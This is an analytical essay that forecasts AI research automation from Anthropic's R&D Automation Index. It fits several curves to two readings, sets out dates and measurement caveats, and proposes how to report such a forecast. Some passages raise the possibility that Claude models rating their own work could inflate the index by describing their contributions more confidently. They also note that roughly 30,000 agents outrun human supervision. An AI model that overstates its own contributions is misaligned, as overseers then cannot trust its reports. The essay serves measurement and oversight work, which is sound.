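The two cases differ by little more than a year for a goal ten doublings away, and by more than 13 years for one thirty doublings away. The second figure holds only if the elasticity stays at 1.3 throughout. That is a strong assumption, since a shortage of experiments or new ideas could bring the elasticity below 1 long before the thirtieth doubling.

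Anthropic's results so far fit both cases. METR found that AI's contribution grew during the year, which a single gain at the start wouldn't explain. But a series of one-off gains, as AI learns to do one research task after another, would look the same until new tasks ran out. Cotra argues that the gain from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because human staff can't grow much faster than before. This suggests a way to tell the cases apart. If the productivity gain from each new model starts to shrink while computing power grows as usual, the pace should fall back. If each ECI point keeps adding more to research than the last, the acceleration is more likely to continue.

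## A worked estimate from a company's automation figure

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The number comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It looks like a percent-complete figure, so it is a good test of the methods described so far.

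### What the index counts

Anthropic grades its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The table shows the four levels that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes.

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
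| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person |

The 26% is the share of work at AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least another 64% was at AL3, where people and Claude collaborated. None of the work was at AL5.

A reading of 100% would mean that Claude led all the measured work and people supervised it. People could still choose which problems to work on. A forecaster can't get a date for full automation from the index, because the share at AL5 is still zero.

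The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides the work and how much weight it gives each piece. Suppose a team has 60 one-hour tasks and 40 eight-hour tasks, and Claude leads 26 of the short ones. Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 7% of the hours. Counting agents' working time would give a very different figure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, or 86% of the total hours. That count covers the whole company, not just AI research.

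The term "supervises" is also vague. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, so people can't have followed each one closely. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If people start approving work they haven't read, some AL4 work will be close to AL5 in practice, but the index may not show it.

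### Three curves through two readings

The calculations below use exactly 1% as the figure for February and count from the end of each month. Counting from the middle of the month would make every date about two weeks earlier.

On a straight line, the index gains 25 points in six months, or 4.17 a month. The remaining 74 points take

74/4.17 ≈ 17.8 months

which puts 100% in late February 2028. The percent-complete formula gives the same answer if February is the starting point.

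On an exponential, a 26-fold increase is 4.70 doublings (log₂ 26), so the index doubles every 1.28 months. Going from 26% to 100% takes another 1.94 doublings:

1.94 × 1.28 ≈ 2.5 months

That puts 100% in mid-November 2026.

In log-odds, the readings are −4.60 and −1.05, a rise of 0.59 a month. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 99% are 4.60, so the remaining times are

(2.20 + 1.05)/0.59 ≈ 5.5 months

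(4.60 + 1.05)/0.59 ≈ 9.5 months

The index would reach 90% in mid-February 2027 and 99% in mid-June.

Anthropic said only that the February figure was below 1%. The last column shows what happens if it was 0.3%.

| Curve and target | February at 1% | February at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 100% | Late February 2028 | Early February 2028 |
| Exponential, 100% | Mid-November 2026 | Late October 2026 |
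| Log-odds line, 90% | Mid-February 2027 | Early January 2027 |
| Log-odds line, 99% | Mid-June 2027 | Early April 2027 |

The straight-line date moves by only two weeks, but the log-odds date for 99% moves by ten weeks. All these dates assume the February figure was 1%, the most it could have been, which if anything makes them too late.

Benjamin Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's data. thezvi quotes him as projecting that Claude will be "leading internal research by mid-2027", which is close to the log-odds date for 99%. Todd adds that near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027, but the AL4 share can't show that.

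Extending the straight line backwards at 4.17 points a month puts the index at zero about a week before the end of February, which would mean that Claude led nothing until then and has gained steadily ever since. A gradual start seems more likely, although a new model could cause an abrupt one, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month. Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so a forecaster should use the chart's other points as well as the two that most news reports quote.

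### Work that Claude may not be able to lead

Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the first 26% may be a poor guide to the rest. A log-odds line partly allows for this because it flattens near the top, but it still assumes the index will approach 100%.

If 30% of the work needs a kind of judgement that Claude doesn't acquire on the present path, the index would follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 70%. That curve fits both readings exactly, as the other three do. It reaches 63% in mid-January 2027 and then nearly stops rising. It is reasonable to worry that Claude won't acquire this judgement, because METR found that models' designs for new evaluations were useless to its staff.

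The index can also move faster or slower than Claude's abilities, because it counts only work that crosses the line between AL3 and AL4. If much of the collaborative work is just short of that line, one better model could push a large share of it across. If most of it is far below, Claude could improve for months with little effect on the index.

### The missing third reading

Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but as of early December 2026, the latest public reading appears to be from August. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the September report in mid-October. So the three forecasts can't be scored directly yet.

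The date when the exponential projection reaches 100% has already passed, and indirect evidence suggests that automation had not reached that level. METR, which finished examining Anthropic's data on 29 October, found that staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizing METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Neither statement strictly rules out 100%, since people still supervise at AL4, but it would be surprising if Claude had led all of Anthropic's research two weeks after METR finished.

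The exponential was bound to fail soon because it would put the index at 200% by late December, so its failure doesn't help choose between the remaining curves. The table gives their predictions for the next two quarters.

| Curve | End of November 2026 | End of February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 39% | 51% |
| Log-odds line | 67% | 92% |
| S-curve with a 70% ceiling | 55% | 67% |

A November reading would distinguish the straight line from the log-odds line fairly well. We couldn't be reasonably sure about the ceiling until February, because the two S-shaped curves are only 12 points apart in November and the ratings could be off by that much.

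### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Written records may also miss some work, such as conversations in which researchers decide what to try next.

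If the models mistook a tenth of the collaborative work for work that Claude led, the true August figure would be about 19%, and the log-odds line would reach 90% at the end of March 2027 instead of mid-February. But an error this large probably didn't affect both readings, because with the same mistake in February, the index could have been under 1% only if people and Claude had collaborated on less than a tenth of the work.

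An error that changes over time would be worse because it would alter the slope. For instance, if newer models describe their own contributions more confidently in the records, the index could rise without any change in who leads.

METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic does not always exaggerate. Outside evaluators could help determine whether any error in the index makes it too high or too low. Anthropic says the evaluators it plans to bring into the company will monitor measures like this one.

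### What a pause does to a percentage

Anthropic's delay to pretraining its next model could push back every date above by about six weeks if Claude's role stopped growing during the delay. It could also change the index by changing the mix of work. Suppose pretraining is 20% of the work and Claude leads 10% of it, while it leads 30% of everything else. The index is then 26%. If pretraining stops and the staff do more of the other work, the index rises to 30% even though Claude hasn't improved. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down. A forecaster should therefore ask for the index in each area of research, since a change in the total could come from either Claude or the mix of work.

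### Leading research and speeding it up

The 26% is a share of the work, not a rate of progress, but many people read it as a measure of speed. Ghaffary, for example, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Suppose Anthropic's researchers do 100 units of work, and the company then adds 35 units of minor experiments that Claude leads and that nobody would have run before. Claude now leads 26% of the work (35/135), but people do as much as they did before. How much faster research goes depends entirely on how useful the extra experiments are. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this objection to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes what work a company does.

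AI can also speed up work that it doesn't lead. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only the 26% of work that AI leads could make research at most 1.35 times as fast, well short of the rough doubling that METR attributes mostly to AI. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from collaborative work outside that 26%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

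Supervision could limit the speedup as Claude leads more of the work. Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention now limits what Anthropic gets from its agents, and employees have responded by building tools to monitor them. Each additional point on the index may therefore add less speed than the last, unless people also get better at checking the work.

Anthropic has updated its statements about speed since the index came out. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, it said that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Anthropic can therefore expect research to double in speed without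 having shown that Claude leads any particular share of it.

Neither figure shows when AI will be better than human researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) reports that an unnamed contact at Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel this would happen in nine months, around July 2027. That is close to the log-odds date for 99%, but the contact gave no evidence, and the two dates are for different events.

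*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the extent of automation separately from its effects. Its suggested measures include how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour. If Claude leads more work and researchers also spend less time on each project, the index measures something that matters for the pace of research. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI is a reason to want such evidence.

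### How to report the estimate

An honest forecast from this index should include at least the following.

| Part of the forecast | What to report |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of Anthropic's measured AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, in the judgement of Anthropic's own models |
| Target | 90%, because a log-odds line never reaches 100% |
| Assumed curve | A log-odds line, with a straight line as the slow case |
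| Dates | Mid-February 2027, with a range from early January to mid-December 2027 |
| Chance of a lower ceiling | A stated probability, such as one in four |
| What would change it | A reading near 39% for November 2026, or one stuck near 67% in February 2027 |

The early end of the range comes from the log-odds line with February at 0.3%, and the late end from the straight line with February at 1%. The one-in-four chance of a ceiling is a judgement, since two readings aren't enough to estimate it. It still belongs in the forecast, because it limits the chance of reaching 90% by the end of 2027 to at most 75%.

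A November reading near 39% would make the late end of the range more likely. If the index were still near 67% in February, the forecaster should raise the estimated probability of a ceiling well above one in four, and stop giving a date for 90% without mentioning that possibility. Both tests depend on Anthropic publishing the readings. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.
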